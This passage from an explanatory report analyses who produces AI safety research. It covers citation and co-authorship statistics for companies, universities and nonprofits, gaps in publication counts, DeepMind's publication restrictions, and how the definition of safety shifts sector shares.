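Company papers may be cited more because the companies are famous, but this effect is hard to separate from the papers' usefulness. A paper from OpenAI will probably get press coverage and a large audience on the day it appears, and researchers can only cite work they have heard of. Company papers also receive more attention online, which fits this explanation, but the same would be true if they were more interesting.

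Citation counts also vary with the type of paper. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) compared papers on the safety of large language models that introduce a benchmark, a standard test for models, with papers that do not. Papers without a benchmark averaged more citations, about 48 each. But among papers on jailbreaks and on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text hijack a model, those with a benchmark scored higher on another measure of citation. If companies and universities publish different mixes of these papers, their average citation counts will differ even if their papers of the same type are cited equally.

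Strauss and colleagues also searched the full set of generative AI papers for eight areas of risk. Dividing citations by papers in each area gives a rough comparison, and companies have the higher average in six of the eight. Papers that mention hospitals or clinicians average about 138 citations if they come from companies and 17 if they come from universities. On model cards, audits and standards, companies are only slightly ahead, with 17 citations per paper to the universities' 15. Universities lead on copyright and on commercial uses such as advertising and hiring. The company averages are based on between 2 and 24 papers per area, so none of these comparisons is reliable alone, but together they suggest that the companies' advantage varies by area.

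### Do companies cite themselves?

Researchers often cite their own earlier work and that of their colleagues. Strauss and colleagues describe no step for removing such citations, so they presumably count towards the totals for both company and university papers.

A rough calculation suggests that self-citation by companies cannot explain most of the gap. If Anthropic had published 100 papers and each cited 20 other Anthropic papers, a high number, that would produce 2,000 citations. Subtracting those from its approximately 6,800 safety citations would still leave it ahead of every university in the sample.

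Companies could also prefer to cite one another. Gnewuch and colleagues found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite other industry-funded papers, but the difference from papers with other kinds of funding was 2%, which is very small compared with a gap of three or four to one. They also found that industry-funded papers cite more recent work than unfunded papers do. This would favour whoever publishes first on a new topic, which in generative AI is often a company with an unreleased model.

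### No independent replication yet

Strauss and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the study in *IEEE Access* in 2026. It analyzes the same 9,439 papers, with the same end date of March 2025, so it does not test the result on new data. No independent replication seems to have appeared. One should be feasible, since the team's own summary, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (AI Disclosures Project, 2025), links to the code. The summary also reports that an outside reader found an error in the first version of the working paper.

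New data could well change these findings. About three-quarters of the safety papers in the conference tracker described earlier date from 2025 or 2026, so most appeared near or after the end of the study's period. They were too recent to have gathered many citations by March 2025, even where the study covers their authors' institutions.

### What a citation shows

Researchers may cite a paper because they built on its central idea, used its model, disagreed with it or needed it as background. Each of these counts as one citation. A high total is therefore fair evidence that a paper was widely noticed and probably useful, but weaker evidence that it changed what other people studied.

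The AI Disclosures Project goes further and concludes that company labs "increasingly set the AI research agenda". A footnote limits this to applied work, because the study does not separate applied from fundamental research. Citation totals do not establish the claim even for applied work. That would require evidence that university researchers took up topics after companies had published on them, and that both groups were not responding to the same event, such as the release of ChatGPT.

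Citations are even less informative about where an idea came from. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not account for originality and suggest that universities often establish the basic concepts that companies then apply and refine. They give transformers, neural networks and reinforcement learning as examples. Transformers are an odd choice, since Google researchers introduced them in 2017, but the point holds for the other two, which have long histories in university research.

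The 2022 InstructGPT paper has 13,000 citations, making it one of the most influential papers on training language models, but it did not introduce the idea of training a system on human preferences. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, who worked mainly at OpenAI and DeepMind, had applied the idea to video games and simulated robots in 2017, and academics had published on learning from human feedback before that. A paper that cites only InstructGPT adds to OpenAI's citation count without crediting the earlier work.

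## How often do universities, companies and nonprofits write papers together?

No one seems to have published the share of AI safety papers with authors from more than one sector. In AI research generally, universities and companies write about 9% to 25% of papers together, depending on the study. The most detailed evidence on safety is a co-authorship network based on 200 well-known papers. It links people or institutions that have written papers together. A chain of co-authors connects nearly everyone in the network, but this can happen even when joint papers between sectors are rare.

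### Joint papers in AI research generally

*Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* covers 20,549 papers published at AAAI and IJCAI, two large AI conferences, from 2010 to 2023. The team took affiliations from the papers themselves because publication databases often omit them for these conferences. They found 1,919 papers (9.3%) with both a company and an academic affiliation. Another 277 papers came from companies alone, so about seven in eight papers with a company affiliation also had an academic one.

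Bosten and Kleinberg's figures for NLP imply a joint share of about 25%. That may be too high, because another count of the same archive found a much lower industry share. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* falls in between. It analysed 29,131 joint papers from AI conferences between 2005 and 2020, and its largest statistical model covers 204,786 papers. If both numbers describe the same collection, about 14% of the papers were joint.

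These averages don't represent the frontier labs well. At AAAI and IJCAI, Microsoft Research Asia had 612 joint papers and Alibaba had 544, but Google had only 57. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind are not among the ten companies with the most joint papers, so each had at most 21 under its own name. The share of joint papers at these conferences peaked around 2020 and then fell, but most safety papers at the leading machine-learning conferences date from 2025 or 2026.

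University researchers seem to lead most joint papers. Since about 2012, around 80% of joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI have had an academic first author. In the conference tracker, Google DeepMind researchers likewise took part in many more safety papers than they led. But the first author did not necessarily set the project's direction, since a doctoral student can be first author on a project that a company mentor proposed.

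None of these studies can show how often nonprofits collaborate, because they divide institutions into only two groups. A paper by a nonprofit and a company would normally count as joint, while one by a nonprofit and a university would count as purely academic.

### A network of 200 safety papers

*What holds AI safety together?* is a post by Anna Thieser and another doctoral student in the social sciences at Columbia University. They collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and graphed the authors and institutions separately.

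They chose the papers by hand to capture what people in the field regard as its canon. They started with landmark papers and added others found on X, on the online forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and through Google Scholar searches for prominent researchers. They then compared the result with four reading lists: LessWrong's selection of its best posts on AI safety, the recommended materials of CHAI at Berkeley, Boaz Barak's syllabus for a Harvard course, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks.

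The author graph links two people if they have written a paper together. Each link from a paper with n authors has a weight of 1/√(n − 1), to stop papers with very long author lists from overwhelming the graph. A link from a paper with ten authors therefore has a weight of 1/3, and a link from a paper with 101 authors has a weight of 1/10. This only partly solves the problem, because each author of the larger paper still gets 100 links with a combined weight of 10, while each author of the smaller one gets 9 links with a combined weight of 3.

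The graph of institutions uses a different formula. If a paper has *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another, the link between the two has a weight of

w = ln(1 + a × b)

For ten authors split 5 and 5, the link's weight is ln(26), or about 3.26. For a 9 and 1 split, it is ln(10), or about 2.30. This is meant to reflect a stronger connection between two institutions when more people from each take part. But the weight also grows with the size of the team. A paper by 50 company researchers and one university professor gets a weight of ln(51), or about 3.93, which is more than the evenly split paper gets.

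More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected group, as do 95.6% of the institutions (347 of 363). This is weaker evidence of collaboration than it seems. Suppose university researchers and company researchers each form a connected group, and together they publish 100 papers. If one of those papers has authors from both groups, all the researchers are connected, although only 1% of the papers are joint. The search method also makes a connected graph more likely, because every paper the students found by looking up a prominent researcher had at least one author who was probably already in the graph.

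### Are the frontier labs insular?

Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each have more papers in the canon than any other institution, but they rank well below elite universities in eigenvector centrality. An institution scores highly on this measure if it has strong links to other institutions that also score highly. The score of institution i is

xᵢ = (wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ) / λ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between institutions i and j, and λ is a constant that makes all the scores consistent with one another. Thieser and her co-author take the labs' low ranks as a sign that their research is more insular than that of universities and nonprofits.

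This is plausible, since a paper written entirely inside a lab adds to the lab's paper count but not to its links with other organisations. However, a lab could write most of its papers with outsiders and still rank low if those outsiders worked at small organisations with few other links.

The formula for the links may also favour universities. If 20 professors from 20 universities sign a position paper, each pair of universities gets a link with a weight of ln(2), or about 0.69, so each university gains a total of about 13.2. That is four times what it would gain from a paper with five authors at the university and five at a lab. A few such position papers could raise many universities in the ranking.

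A more direct measure would be the share of each lab's papers that have an outside author, but the post does not report it. The post links to the list of papers, so a reader could calculate that share, as well as the share of the 200 papers that have authors from more than one sector.

The third measure is assortativity, which shows whether links tend to join institutions of the same type. It can be calculated like Cohen's kappa:

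r = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Here o is the share of links that join two institutions of the same type, and e is the share expected if type made no difference. A value of 1 means institutions link only to their own type, and 0 means they mix as expected by chance. The students report a value of 0.087, presumably with universities, companies and other sectors as the types. If half of all links were expected to fall within a sector by chance, this value would mean that about 54% of links fall within one.

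By this measure, institutions collaborate across sectors nearly as often as within them. But the graph of institutions omits collaboration inside an institution. A paper by 50 OpenAI employees creates 1,225 links in the graph of authors and none in the graph of institutions. This may be why academic and company authors form distinct clusters in the author graph, even though the low assortativity of the institution graph suggests that sectors are well mixed. Labs can work mainly in-house and still write their other papers with a wide range of partners.

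### Researchers who change sectors

Some connections between sectors come from people rather than joint papers. Thieser and her co-author find that authors who list different institutions on different papers make up under 10% of all authors but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness centrality.

Betweenness centrality measures how often an author lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two other people. For author v it is

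B(v) = the sum of σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ over all pairs of other authors s and t

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest chains between s and t, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v. Suppose a researcher writes a paper with four colleagues at a university, moves to a company, and writes another with four colleagues there. Every chain between the two groups passes through this researcher, who gets a score of 4 × 4 = 16. The other eight authors score 0.

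Neither paper has mixed affiliations, since each paper's authors all worked in the same place at the time. The graph of institutions would not link the university to the company either. People who change jobs could therefore connect a field's universities and companies even if the two never wrote a paper together. Thieser and her co-author report that most authors with multiple affiliations moved in mid-career, and that only a minority were graduate students who published at a university and then left for a company or nonprofit.

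At most about 300 of the 1,815 authors, or one in six, can be above the 75th percentile, because 60% of those above it have multiple affiliations and fewer than 182 authors in total do. If a full quarter were above it, that would be about 454 authors, of whom about 272 would have multiple affiliations.

The likely explanation is that most authors score exactly zero. Anyone with only one paper in the canon scores zero, because that person's co-authors are already linked directly to one another. If more than three-quarters of authors score zero, the 75th percentile is zero, and everyone with a score above zero is above it.

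This weakens the finding, because an author needs at least two papers in the canon to score above zero, and at least two papers to list different institutions on different papers. So the result partly reflects how people with several well-known papers differ from people with one. The students note that multiply affiliated authors are overrepresented at every threshold they tried, but changing the threshold does not solve this problem. It would be more informative to compare authors who moved with authors who stayed and have the same number of papers.

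The finding could still be right, because people who have worked in two places have had two sets of colleagues and would naturally connect them. But it is hard to tell how much of their high betweenness comes from having moved and how much from having published more.

Few joint papers seem to be led by people who hold posts at both a company and an academic institution. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* reports that the first or last author listed both kinds of affiliation on 1,277 of the 29,131 joint papers, or about 4%.

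### Objections to the network

Readers of the post questioned the size and selection of the sample. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers and that several other fellowship programmes also list their publications. He estimated that adding these would bring the corpus to 400 or 500 papers, many of them not in the original 200. Another suggested testing whether the results changed with a much larger and less selective corpus. Thieser agreed that this was an important check and said they planned to do it eventually. They had avoided keywords because they feared these would distort the picture of such a fragmented field.

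A third reader argued that the canon reflects what a few communities consider important. Around 5,000 papers on Google Scholar cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers, and even a strict filter would leave many more papers than the canon contains. Thieser replied that every purposive sample reflects opinions, which was why they were asking for comments. They had considered using citations but could not find a convincing way to adjust for the age of papers in such a fast-moving field. They also thought co-authorship was easier to interpret, since a citation can mean many things.

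That is a good reason to study co-authorship, but it does not answer the objection to the sample. One could use citations to find papers and still draw links only between co-authors. The canon also probably contains little AI ethics research, and Roytburg and Miller found that over 80% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. A corpus based on the broad definition of safety might therefore be less well connected.

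The most specific objection is that the affiliation a fellow lists on a paper changes the graph. Suppose a doctoral student at Oxford spends a MATS fellowship on a project with a mentor at Anthropic. If the student lists only Oxford, the graph links Oxford to Anthropic. If the student lists only MATS, the graph links MATS to Anthropic. The same work therefore makes either a university or a nonprofit look more central.

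Thieser accepted that universities might appear central because of this, and said they would check how many of the authors with multiple affiliations were mentors or fellows. Just adding the missing MATS papers would not fix the problem, and would make universities look even more central if most fellows list their universities. The students would need to record the programme separately, as the conference tracker does when it searches the acknowledgments.

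The post also doesn't compare AI safety with another field. An assortativity of 0.087 and a few well-connected people who change jobs may be typical of computer science. Thieser said they had considered comparing safety with blockchain mechanism design, which also has strong ties to industry, and were interested in a reader's suggestion to use AI capabilities research.

The students promised a follow-up with corrected graphs, but none seems to have appeared. The closest thing is the abstract of *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026. The paper includes a study of collaboration networks in a hand-picked set of safety publications. According to the abstract, researchers with "hybrid credentials" connect the academic and for-profit worlds, but it gives no numbers.

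The abstract and the post both describe AI safety as a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge and resources but remain independent. This idea may well predate the network. Thieser and the sociologist Gil Eyal presented it in March 2025 in a talk based on 168 job advertisements, according to Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025). The network is compatible with the idea, but it would probably look much the same if researchers simply changed jobs often.

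### Little co-authorship between leading labs and universities

Strauss and colleagues report in a footnote finding "surprisingly little co-authorship" between their five companies and six universities. They do not give a number, and readers cannot calculate one from the published totals. They add that academics constantly move to company labs and back.

This can be reconciled with the network, which connects people who have moved between sectors whether or not those sectors write papers together. Strauss and colleagues also find movement between sectors but little joint writing. They look for collaboration between only eleven institutions, while the network has 363. A paper by DeepMind and Oxford would link two sectors in the network but would not count as co-authorship between the groups they compare.

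Counting only one affiliation per author can also hide some collaboration. Suppose a professor lists both Stanford and Google on a paper, and all the other authors are at Stanford. The paper counts as joint if the professor is assigned to Google, but as purely academic if the professor is assigned to Stanford. This could matter because the network's most important connectors have had more than one affiliation, although most of them seem to have held their posts one after another.

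The companies have many outside co-authors, though few are at the six universities. Strauss and colleagues count 383 company safety papers, but only 255 under fractional counting. The remaining credit, equivalent to 128 papers, belongs to people elsewhere. Because outsiders can't hold all the credit for any company paper, more than 128 of the 383, or at least a third, must have an outside author. If outsiders typically made up half the authors on these papers, about two-thirds of the 383 would have one.

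These outsiders could work at universities, nonprofits or other companies, so this is not the share of papers that mix sectors. Authors with missing affiliations may also count as outsiders. But the figures do not suggest that the five companies write nearly all their safety papers alone.

The same calculation gives outsiders 33% of the credit on the companies' 383 safety papers and 41% on their 2,157 other generative AI papers. This comparison is rough, and the difference may come from the mix of companies rather than the subject. Anthropic publishes mostly on safety, and Strauss and colleagues collected its work from its own website, where posts written only by employees are probably more common than in a database of papers.

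### Are joint papers cited more?

The best evidence on how often joint papers are cited comes from AI in general. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* compared citations to papers by university teams, company teams and mixed teams. Before any adjustment, papers by mixed teams were the most likely to be among the 10% most cited of their year, followed by papers by company teams.

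The team then modelled the logarithm of the citations that each of 149,303 papers received in its first three years. They adjusted for the number of authors, the field, the year, and the authors' experience and earlier citations. The table converts their estimates into approximate differences in citations, assuming they used natural logarithms.

| Mixed teams compared with | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
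|---|---|---|
| University teams | 63% more citations | 39% more |
| Company teams | 25% more citations | 15% more |

The advantage shrinks after the adjustment but does not disappear. The paper describes it as going away in one passage and as diminished in another, but the estimates support the second description.

Part of the raw advantage comes from who joins these teams. The more senior researchers on mixed teams have an average h-index of about 32, compared with 23 on university or company teams. (The h-index applies the rule of the h5-index to one researcher's papers.) Companies may also choose to work with academics whose projects already look promising, and the adjustment would only partly account for this.

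Joint papers also resemble the work of whichever sector leads them. Those with company researchers as both first and last author were the most likely to be highly cited, while those with academics in both positions were cited less but were more novel, as measured by unusual combinations of references. About four in five joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI have an academic first author, so the highly cited kind may be less common. An average for all joint papers is therefore a poor guide to what a university gains by working with a company. No one seems to have repeated the comparison for AI safety.

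## What safety research do publication counts miss?

Publication counts miss unpublished work and work that appears outside the sources searched. If they missed the same fraction of each sector's research, each sector's share of the total would still be right. Suppose a corpus should contain 80 university papers and 20 company papers but lacks a quarter of each. It would then contain 60 and 15, and companies would still account for 20%.

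But publication counts probably miss more work from some types of organizations than from others. University researchers usually need papers to advance their careers, while companies can put results on their own websites or keep them private, and nonprofits often write reports or forum posts. For most of the gaps in the table, there is much better evidence that work is missing than of how much is missing.

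| Missing work | Sector most likely understated | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that a database does not link to a company | Companies | Firm for Anthropic |
| Company web posts and system cards | Companies | Firm, but the amount is unknown |
| Nonprofit reports and forum posts | Nonprofits | Firm for forum posts, but the sector is a guess |
| Workshop papers | Unclear | Many counts exclude them, but the effect is a guess |
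| Rejected papers | Unclear | A guess |
| Work published only in Chinese | Universities, perhaps also companies | The Research Almanac excludes it, but the effect is a guess |
| Unpublished company research | Companies | DeepMind's former chief executive confirms the practice, but the amount is a guess |

### Anthropic's papers in OpenAlex

Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex when they built their sample. They searched for institutions by their identifiers in the Research Organization Registry, and say OpenAlex includes most papers on arXiv. Anthropic has posted papers on arXiv, including one from 2022 on constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles. Some of Anthropic's papers may well have been in OpenAlex without a link to the company. If so, a count of all AI papers would include them, but a count by sector would label them as unknown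 or credit only the co-authors' institutions.

This gap would have changed the number of papers only slightly but the number of citations a lot. With fractional counting, Anthropic's 62 papers were only 4% of the five companies' generative AI papers, but Anthropic received about a third of the companies' safety citations. A sample from OpenAlex alone would have included none of Anthropic's safety citations.

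Strauss and colleagues added research from company websites only for Anthropic and OpenAI, so their count still excludes research that appeared only on Google DeepMind's or Meta's site. This could make DeepMind's output look smaller relative to Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

### Web posts and system cards

Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, which is reasonable in a count of papers but omits some of the companies' safety work, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. System cards can also be hard to separate from papers. OpenAI put its o1 system card on arXiv, so a search of preprints could count it as a paper.

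Web posts are hard to count consistently. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. These totals do not show which company does the most research, because a post on a company's website is not equivalent to a paper in an index. Finke also thinks OpenAI has a higher bar for publishing posts than Anthropic.

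The posts are only part of OpenAI's output. The conference tracker lists OpenAI researchers on 74 safety papers at three conferences between 2019 and 2026, more than the 59 posts Finke found on all subjects.

Finke estimated what share of each company's output was about safety. A language model, Gemini Flash 3, read the titles and gave each one a probability of being about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to 0 or 1. A title rated 45% safety, 30% capabilities and 25% other would count as not about safety, even though safety was the most likely category.

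Finke fitted a separate trend line for each company, allowing it to bend at several points. The safety share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. But the confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, even at the 90% level, so the differences between the companies are uncertain.

One reader objected that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate site for alignment research, which Finke had not searched. Finke agreed that a second version should include that site. If, for example, 40 of the 86 posts were about safety and the other site had 20 more, the safety share would rise from 47% to 57%. If Anthropic had gradually moved its safety posts to the other site, that alone could have produced the downward trend.

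Another reader objected that the labs do not publish most of their research on language-model capabilities. DeepMind can freely publish its work on scientific subjects, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its research. In the reader's view, the important question is how much research on frontier models is about safety, and public data cannot answer it. Finke had expected successful results to appear after a delay of about six months. The reader replied that frontier labs rarely share research that improves their best models, but many still publish commercially useful safety work.

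If the reader is right that labs keep most of their capabilities research secret but publish more of their safety research, published work would overstate how much of their research on frontier models is about safety. Secrecy would have less effect on a count of safety papers by sector.

### Forum posts and nonprofit reports

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv for *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). The forum had more of the theoretical work, and arXiv had more of the applied work. Counting only the papers would have missed three-quarters of these items, but probably a smaller share of the research, since a post can be much shorter than a paper.

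Evidence from 2022 also suggests that the Alignment Forum was important. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a survey in which about half the respondents said the forum was their main platform for sharing research. This may have changed, because large conferences now publish far more safety papers.

Publication counts probably understate nonprofits' research most. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, describe the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, as historically one of the main proponents of agent foundations, a highly theoretical subject. If theory appears mostly on the forum, a count of papers will miss much of it. But university and company researchers also post there, and posts do not normally list affiliations, so finding each sector's share would require looking up every author. Volunteers at StampyAI maintain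 the software that collects Kirchner and colleagues' dataset, so an updated count should be feasible.

A report published only on a nonprofit's website would not appear in Scopus or in any count of conference papers. Reports are easier to find if the organisation also puts them on a preprint server, as Delaney and colleagues did with their own report, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

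### Workshops, rejected papers and work in Chinese

Many studies leave out workshops, the smaller meetings attached to a conference. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) retrieved 34,190 papers from 2019 to January 2024, mainly from conferences on machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction, but did not include workshops. The conference tracker omits them too. Workshops often accept early work, so omitting them may particularly affect how much work by students and fellows is counted. The omission could lower the count for universities or for nonprofits, depending on which affiliation the fellows list.

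Counts of conference papers miss more rejected work than counts that include preprints, since many rejected papers stay online. A university group may keep resubmitting a rejected paper because its students need publications, while a company team may move on. If so, conference counts understate companies' share of safety research, but this is a guess.

The Research Almanac counts only papers with an English title or abstract. This rule probably affects Chinese universities and research institutes most, because they are the largest Chinese producers of safety research in its data. It could also exclude some papers from Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The number of missing papers may be small, because many Chinese journals print English abstracts.

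### 80 papers from three frontier labs

Delaney and colleagues searched both company websites and arXiv and found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They defined this as technical research on developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They excluded work on systems already in use, technical tools for AI governance and ways to make society more resilient to AI.

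One study of safety research at three companies found papers by reading the posts on the companies' websites and following the links to research. It also used software to find arXiv papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies, then checked the results by hand. A university-led paper would therefore count if a company linked to it, but not if it appeared only on arXiv.

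Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, in April 2023. Delaney and colleagues counted Brain's work only after the merger, so the 80 papers exclude any safety research that Brain published in 2022 or early 2023.

Their first version left out some relevant arXiv papers because of problems in the code. They finished a corrected version on 25 September 2024. Its results list 19 papers on interpretability, but one passage still refers to 17, presumably because they did not update it.

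Even the corrected search misses relevant work. It found no papers mainly about risks from interactions between AI systems, but Delaney and colleagues name several DeepMind papers relevant to this subject. The search left these out because, for example, the first author was at another institution, DeepMind's website did not link to the paper, or the title contained no search term, as with "Melting Pot 2.0".

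The total is now useful mainly as history, since most of the safety papers in the conference tracker appeared after the study's period.

### Why companies might withhold safety research

Delaney and colleagues say the omission of unpublished work is potentially a significant limitation. They give several reasons why companies might not publish:

- The research could help people who want to get around a model's safeguards.
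- Some safety techniques also make models more capable, so competitors could benefit.
- Foreign governments could use the results, which may raise national security concerns.
- Writing a paper takes time, and the company may not think it is worth the effort.

These reasons apply more to some subjects than to others. Delaney and colleagues think that interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish, but that publishing some research on robustness to attacks could help attackers. A count of papers could therefore understate companies' work on robustness more than on interpretability. Research that deliberately creates examples of misalignment also carries a legal risk, because a company is more likely to be found negligent if it demonstrably knew its product might be unsafe.

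Company secrecy can also reduce the number of university papers. Strauss and colleagues say that academic partnerships with companies typically give researchers very limited access and require the company's approval to publish. If a company blocks a joint paper, it is missing from both sectors' publication counts.

### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had made it harder for researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy intended to protect the company's competitive position. Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) says the new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers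 about generative AI.

Some of the withheld work seems to have concerned safety. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. El Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, an Arabic summary of the report, gives more detail, saying that DeepMind stopped a paper that found its Gemini model less capable and less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4, and blocked another on security flaws in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on OpenAI.

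El Balad reports that a person close to DeepMind disputed part of this, saying the company does not block security research but follows a responsible disclosure policy, which gives companies time to fix flaws before anyone publishes them. Nolan reports that DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research. All four articles draw on the same Financial Times report, so they do not corroborate one another.

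Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told Albergotti in a January 2026 interview that commercial pressure meant some work "can't be shared quite as openly anymore" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, 2026). He called this a shame but understandable. He was talking about AI research in general, so his comments do not show how much safety research DeepMind holds back. Finke reports hearing from DeepMind safety researchers that it had become harder to get resources or permission to publish, but this is second-hand.

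### Did public research fall between 2023 and 2024?

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the institutions they studied published fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023. Excluding Meta, the drop was steepest at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may have deliberately published less, and that its move from pure research to developing Gemini probably contributed.

But Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also had notable drops. Universities have much less reason to hide research from competitors, and their interest in language models is unlikely to have fallen just as the field was booming. The conference tracker's three conferences had about a third more papers in total in 2024 than in 2023. A more likely explanation is that OpenAlex had not yet recorded all the papers from 2024, or their affiliations, when Strauss and colleagues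 collected their data. The Research Almanac's latest years have the same problem.

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised to find a similar drop in arXiv papers in recent years. In *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a shorter version of their study, they report that the drop was spurious and that they corrected the dataset.

Incomplete data would not necessarily explain why DeepMind's drop was larger than the others. A staff shortage seems an unlikely cause. Nolan cites Zeki Data, a company that tracks AI workers, which estimates that DeepMind's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 27% a year. But many of these people may have moved from research to products. In that case, the papers are missing because the research was never done, rather than because it was hidden.

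An embargo could also cause a temporary drop. Suppose a lab finishes 100 papers a year at a steady rate and on 1 January starts delaying each one by six months. It would publish only about 50 papers that year, then return to 100 the next. DeepMind's embargo covered only some papers, so the effect would have been smaller. The embargo could explain a drop in 2024 only if it was in force well before the Financial Times reported it.

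The drop is in generative AI papers as a whole, so companies did not necessarily publish less safety research. Strauss and colleagues report that research on alignment and on testing and evaluation accelerated notably.

### How much would the labs have to withhold?

The conference tracker allows a rough estimate of how much unpublished research would change the labs' share of safety research. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have authors on about 5% to 10% of its safety papers. If they published 10 papers out of 100 and withheld one comparable paper for each, their true share would be 20 out of 110, or 18%. To reach half, they would have to withhold eight papers for every one they published, or eighteen if their published share were 5%.

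This calculation assumes that the other sectors have no missing papers, which favours the labs. The reporting on DeepMind describes delays and a few blocked papers, not secrecy on this scale. Still, only the labs know how much safety research they have kept private, and OpenAI and Anthropic may have different rules from DeepMind's.

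## Does the definition of safety change which sector leads?

The definition can change which sector leads, but in the best available data it mostly changes the size of the lead. Strauss and colleagues compared five companies and six universities, and found that the universities published more safety papers while the companies received more citations. Excluding ethics and bias would probably raise the companies' share of both, but wouldn't change which sector leads on either. The definition does change the leader in a smaller comparison of papers on the risks of AI products, where companies have slightly more citations than universities, but fewer once papers on hallucinations and similar errors are excluded.

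The definition of safety affects which sector leads because sectors specialise in different topics. If companies write few papers on fairness and many on alignment, a definition that includes fairness lowers their share of safety papers.

### How topics change a sector's share

Suppose every paper in a corpus belongs to exactly one topic. A sector's overall share is then the average of its shares within the topics, weighted by the size of each topic:

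S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where sᵢ is the sector's share of the papers in topic i, wᵢ is that topic's share of the whole corpus, and k is the number of topics. The formula works for any-author and fractional counting, provided that every topic uses the same rule.

If we remove topic j from the definition, the sector's share becomes

S′ = (S − wⱼsⱼ) / (1 − wⱼ)

Removing a topic from the definition of safety raises a sector's overall share if the sector's share of that topic is below its overall share. The increase is larger if the topic is large or the sector contributes almost nothing to it.

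The next table describes an invented field of 1,000 papers, each from a single sector.

| Topic | Papers | Universities | Companies | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and bias | 400 | 360 | 20 | 20 |
| Robustness | 300 | 225 | 60 | 15 |
| Alignment | 200 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Control | 100 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The companies' shares of the four topics are 5%, 20%, 50% and 30%. Their overall share is 0.4 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.1 × 30% = 21%. Narrower definitions give very different results:

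| What counts as safety | Universities | Companies | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four topics | 67% | 21% | 13% |
| Everything except ethics and bias | 51% | 32% | 18% |
| Alignment and control | 27% | 43% | 30% |
| Control alone | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Each sector leads under at least one definition. No one seems to have published topic-by-topic shares that include nonprofits, so we can check the effect of the definition only for companies and universities.

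### What do companies work on?

Strauss and colleagues put each safety paper into one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation;
- alignment;
- ethics and bias;
- interpretability and transparency;
- privacy and security;
- policy and governance;
- the safety of AI agents;
- risks after release, such as addictive or persuasive products.

The companies concentrate on alignment and on testing and evaluation. They publish little on policy or on risks after release, and almost nothing on agents. Google DeepMind also does noticeable work on privacy and security, which Strauss and colleagues attribute to its commercial need to offer products securely through the cloud.

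Ethics and bias is mainly an academic subject in these data. The detailed results in Strauss and colleagues' paper support the claim that it is far more prominent in the universities' citations than in the companies', but not their stronger statement, made at one point, that only academic researchers now pay attention to it.

Some of this contrast may come from how the papers were labelled. Each paper could have only one category, and Strauss and colleagues observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be dealt with before release. A company paper on whether a chatbot favours certain groups might therefore count as alignment if its abstract is about the model's values. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with several papers on sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user), which were classified under alignment and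 other categories instead of risks after release.

Delaney and colleagues used a narrower definition and found a similar concentration. They sorted the 80 papers they had collected from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic:

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
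| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous skills | 2 | 3% |
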